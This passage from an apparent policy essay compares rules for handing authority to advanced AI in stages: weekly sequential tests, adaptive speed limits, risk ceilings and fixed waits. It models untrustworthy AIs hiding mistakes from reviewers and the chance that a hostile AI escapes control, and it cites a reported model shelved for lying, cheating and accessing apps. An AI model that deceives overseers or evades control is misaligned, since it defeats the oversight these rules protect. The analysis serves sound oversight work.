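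Gan also finds a policy that works if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. The company does only safety research for the first 12 months, then follows its original development path a year late. Because its computing power has quadrupled by then, the same capability research takes one-eighth of that power instead of half, and the company uses the rest for safety. At a productivity of 0.69, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent in the fitted scenario at full speed. Customers receive nothing for 30 months and so lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service. Nobody knows whether a suitable rule exists for productivity between 0.57 and 0.69.

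This approach suits people who cannot agree on a best guess, because they need to agree only on the lowest productivity they must allow for. If they can rule out anything below the fitted value, 7.5 months of initial safety research is enough, and the five-year penalty falls to 4.1 percent. People who disagree about the total risk get the same two thresholds if they scale the ceiling to match their estimates.

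However, the thresholds assume that early safety knowledge keeps its value as models improve. If it loses half its value by the end, this policy requires productivity above the fitted value. A monthly ceiling also does little by itself to limit total risk. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the cumulative chance of catastrophe would be 77 percent.

### A fixed wait

The simplest rule is a fixed delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Amodei would combine this with mandatory risk assessments and outside testing.

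A regulator can check a date much more easily than a likelihood ratio, and a company cannot shorten a fixed wait by arguing about a test result. But 60 to 90 days may not be long enough to reach a conclusion. With the weekly reviews described above, only 47 percent of trustworthy AIs and 63 percent of untrustworthy ones would reach a boundary within 8 weeks, rising to 74 and 84 percent within 12 weeks. A fixed wait therefore works better as a minimum testing period than as a substitute for deciding what the tests must show.

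When research or testing goes worse than expected, something has to give way, and the rules differ in what that is.

| Rule | What planners must agree on beforehand | What gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Wald's test | The weight of each signal and the acceptable errors | The length of the stage |
| Adaptive speed limit | Their starting beliefs about the AI | The pace of the transfer |
| Ceiling alone | The hazard at each level of capability | The finishing date |
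| Ceiling and deadline | The same hazards and the lowest possible productivity of safety research | Services to customers |
| Fixed wait | The number of days | The risk that remains at the end |

In Gan's scenario, a ceiling alone would delay development by 25 months if safety research were half as productive as expected, and by 52 months if it were a quarter as productive. A company with a one-year lead would be under great pressure to break such a rule.

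### A draft rule and who would judge it

For a stage in which an AI defends some of a company's data centres, planners might write:

- Each week, add 0.41 for a clean review and subtract 1.39 for a hidden mistake.
- Extend the AI's authority at 2.89 and withdraw it at −2.25.
- End the stage after 16 weeks, and extend the AI's authority only if the total is above −0.98.
- Start a new count if developers retrain the AI, but allow only one restart.

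Suppose that after the seven-week run above, the AI's supporters argue that trustworthy AIs hide mistakes in 20 percent of weeks, not 10. Using their figure would raise the final total from −2.54 to −0.93 and confidence in the AI from 24 to 61 percent, just enough to prefer it to the fallback. They might be right, but planners should settle the rate before the stage starts. The people who decide what counts as a hidden mistake should also not depend on the AI's success for their jobs or bonuses.

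OpenAI judged its own model when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, after the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The news came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, the model had become less likely to give up on hard tasks, but OpenAI did not let this improvement offset the worse safety results.

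The case is good evidence that tests can stop a release, but weaker evidence that a company would obey a rule in a staged transfer. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, did not name the two evaluations, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI set its standard before seeing the results. Halting was also fairly cheap because OpenAI still had a new model to sell. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the bar was particularly high for models released to users. The first stages of a transfer might take place inside the company, where the bar could be lower.

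### Reasons to break the rule

Competition can make it rational to ignore a halt. Suppose two companies each have an AI that is 46 percent likely to be trustworthy. If both halt, the fallback has a 60 percent chance of success. But if one company expects the other to transfer authority to its AI anyway, halting alone leaves about a 46 percent chance of success, the same as if it went ahead too. Both could therefore go ahead even though both would prefer to stop.

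A company with a clear lead can pause without anyone else's agreement. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* describes this kind of pause as relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends once a competitor catches up. However, the leading companies may be only a few months apart. A government could require all of them to pause, but if it exempted national security, development might shift to the military, with less public oversight.

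Managers who have already spent money on a stage may also be tempted to retrain the AI and try again, even though going ahead does not recover that money. In the weekly example, an untrustworthy AI has about a 4 percent chance of reaching the transfer boundary. If retraining leaves it equally untrustworthy and planners restart the count each time, it has about a one-in-three chance of reaching the boundary at least once in ten attempts.

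Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, among the rules with their worst-case guarantee, only the adaptive speed limit gives a regulator who treats past payments as sunk no reason to replace it partway through. This helps when a regulator is tempted to change course, but not when a company evades the cap.

People can also break a rule by never acting on good news. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares this to a swimmer who has resolved to enter cold water but keeps deciding to wait another minute. Leaders who fear blame for a disaster could keep postponing a transfer in the same way while outside risk accumulates. An end date guards against this only if the rule also states what happens on that date.

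### The cost of halting wrongly

Some trustworthy AIs will fail the test even if everyone follows the rule. Suppose 80 of 100 AIs are trustworthy. Under the weekly test, planners would wrongly halt about 5 of them and correctly halt about 19 of the 20 untrustworthy ones. If the fallback after a halt succeeds 60 percent of the time and the outside hazard is 1 percent a month, about 87 of the 100 cases would end in success, compared with 80 if planners transferred authority immediately. If the fallback succeeds only 30 percent of the time, the test would bring almost no benefit.

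A wrongful halt can also discredit later ones. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause when it would help.

Planners can reduce wrongful halts by lowering b, the acceptable chance of halting a trustworthy AI. Reducing b from 10 to 2 percent moves the halting boundary from −2.25 to −3.86, so two hidden mistakes in the first two weeks would no longer be enough to stop the stage. But an untrustworthy AI would also keep its authority for longer. That delay is reasonable if the AI can do little damage during the stage and the fallback is poor, but not if each extra week gives a hostile AI a real chance to escape control.
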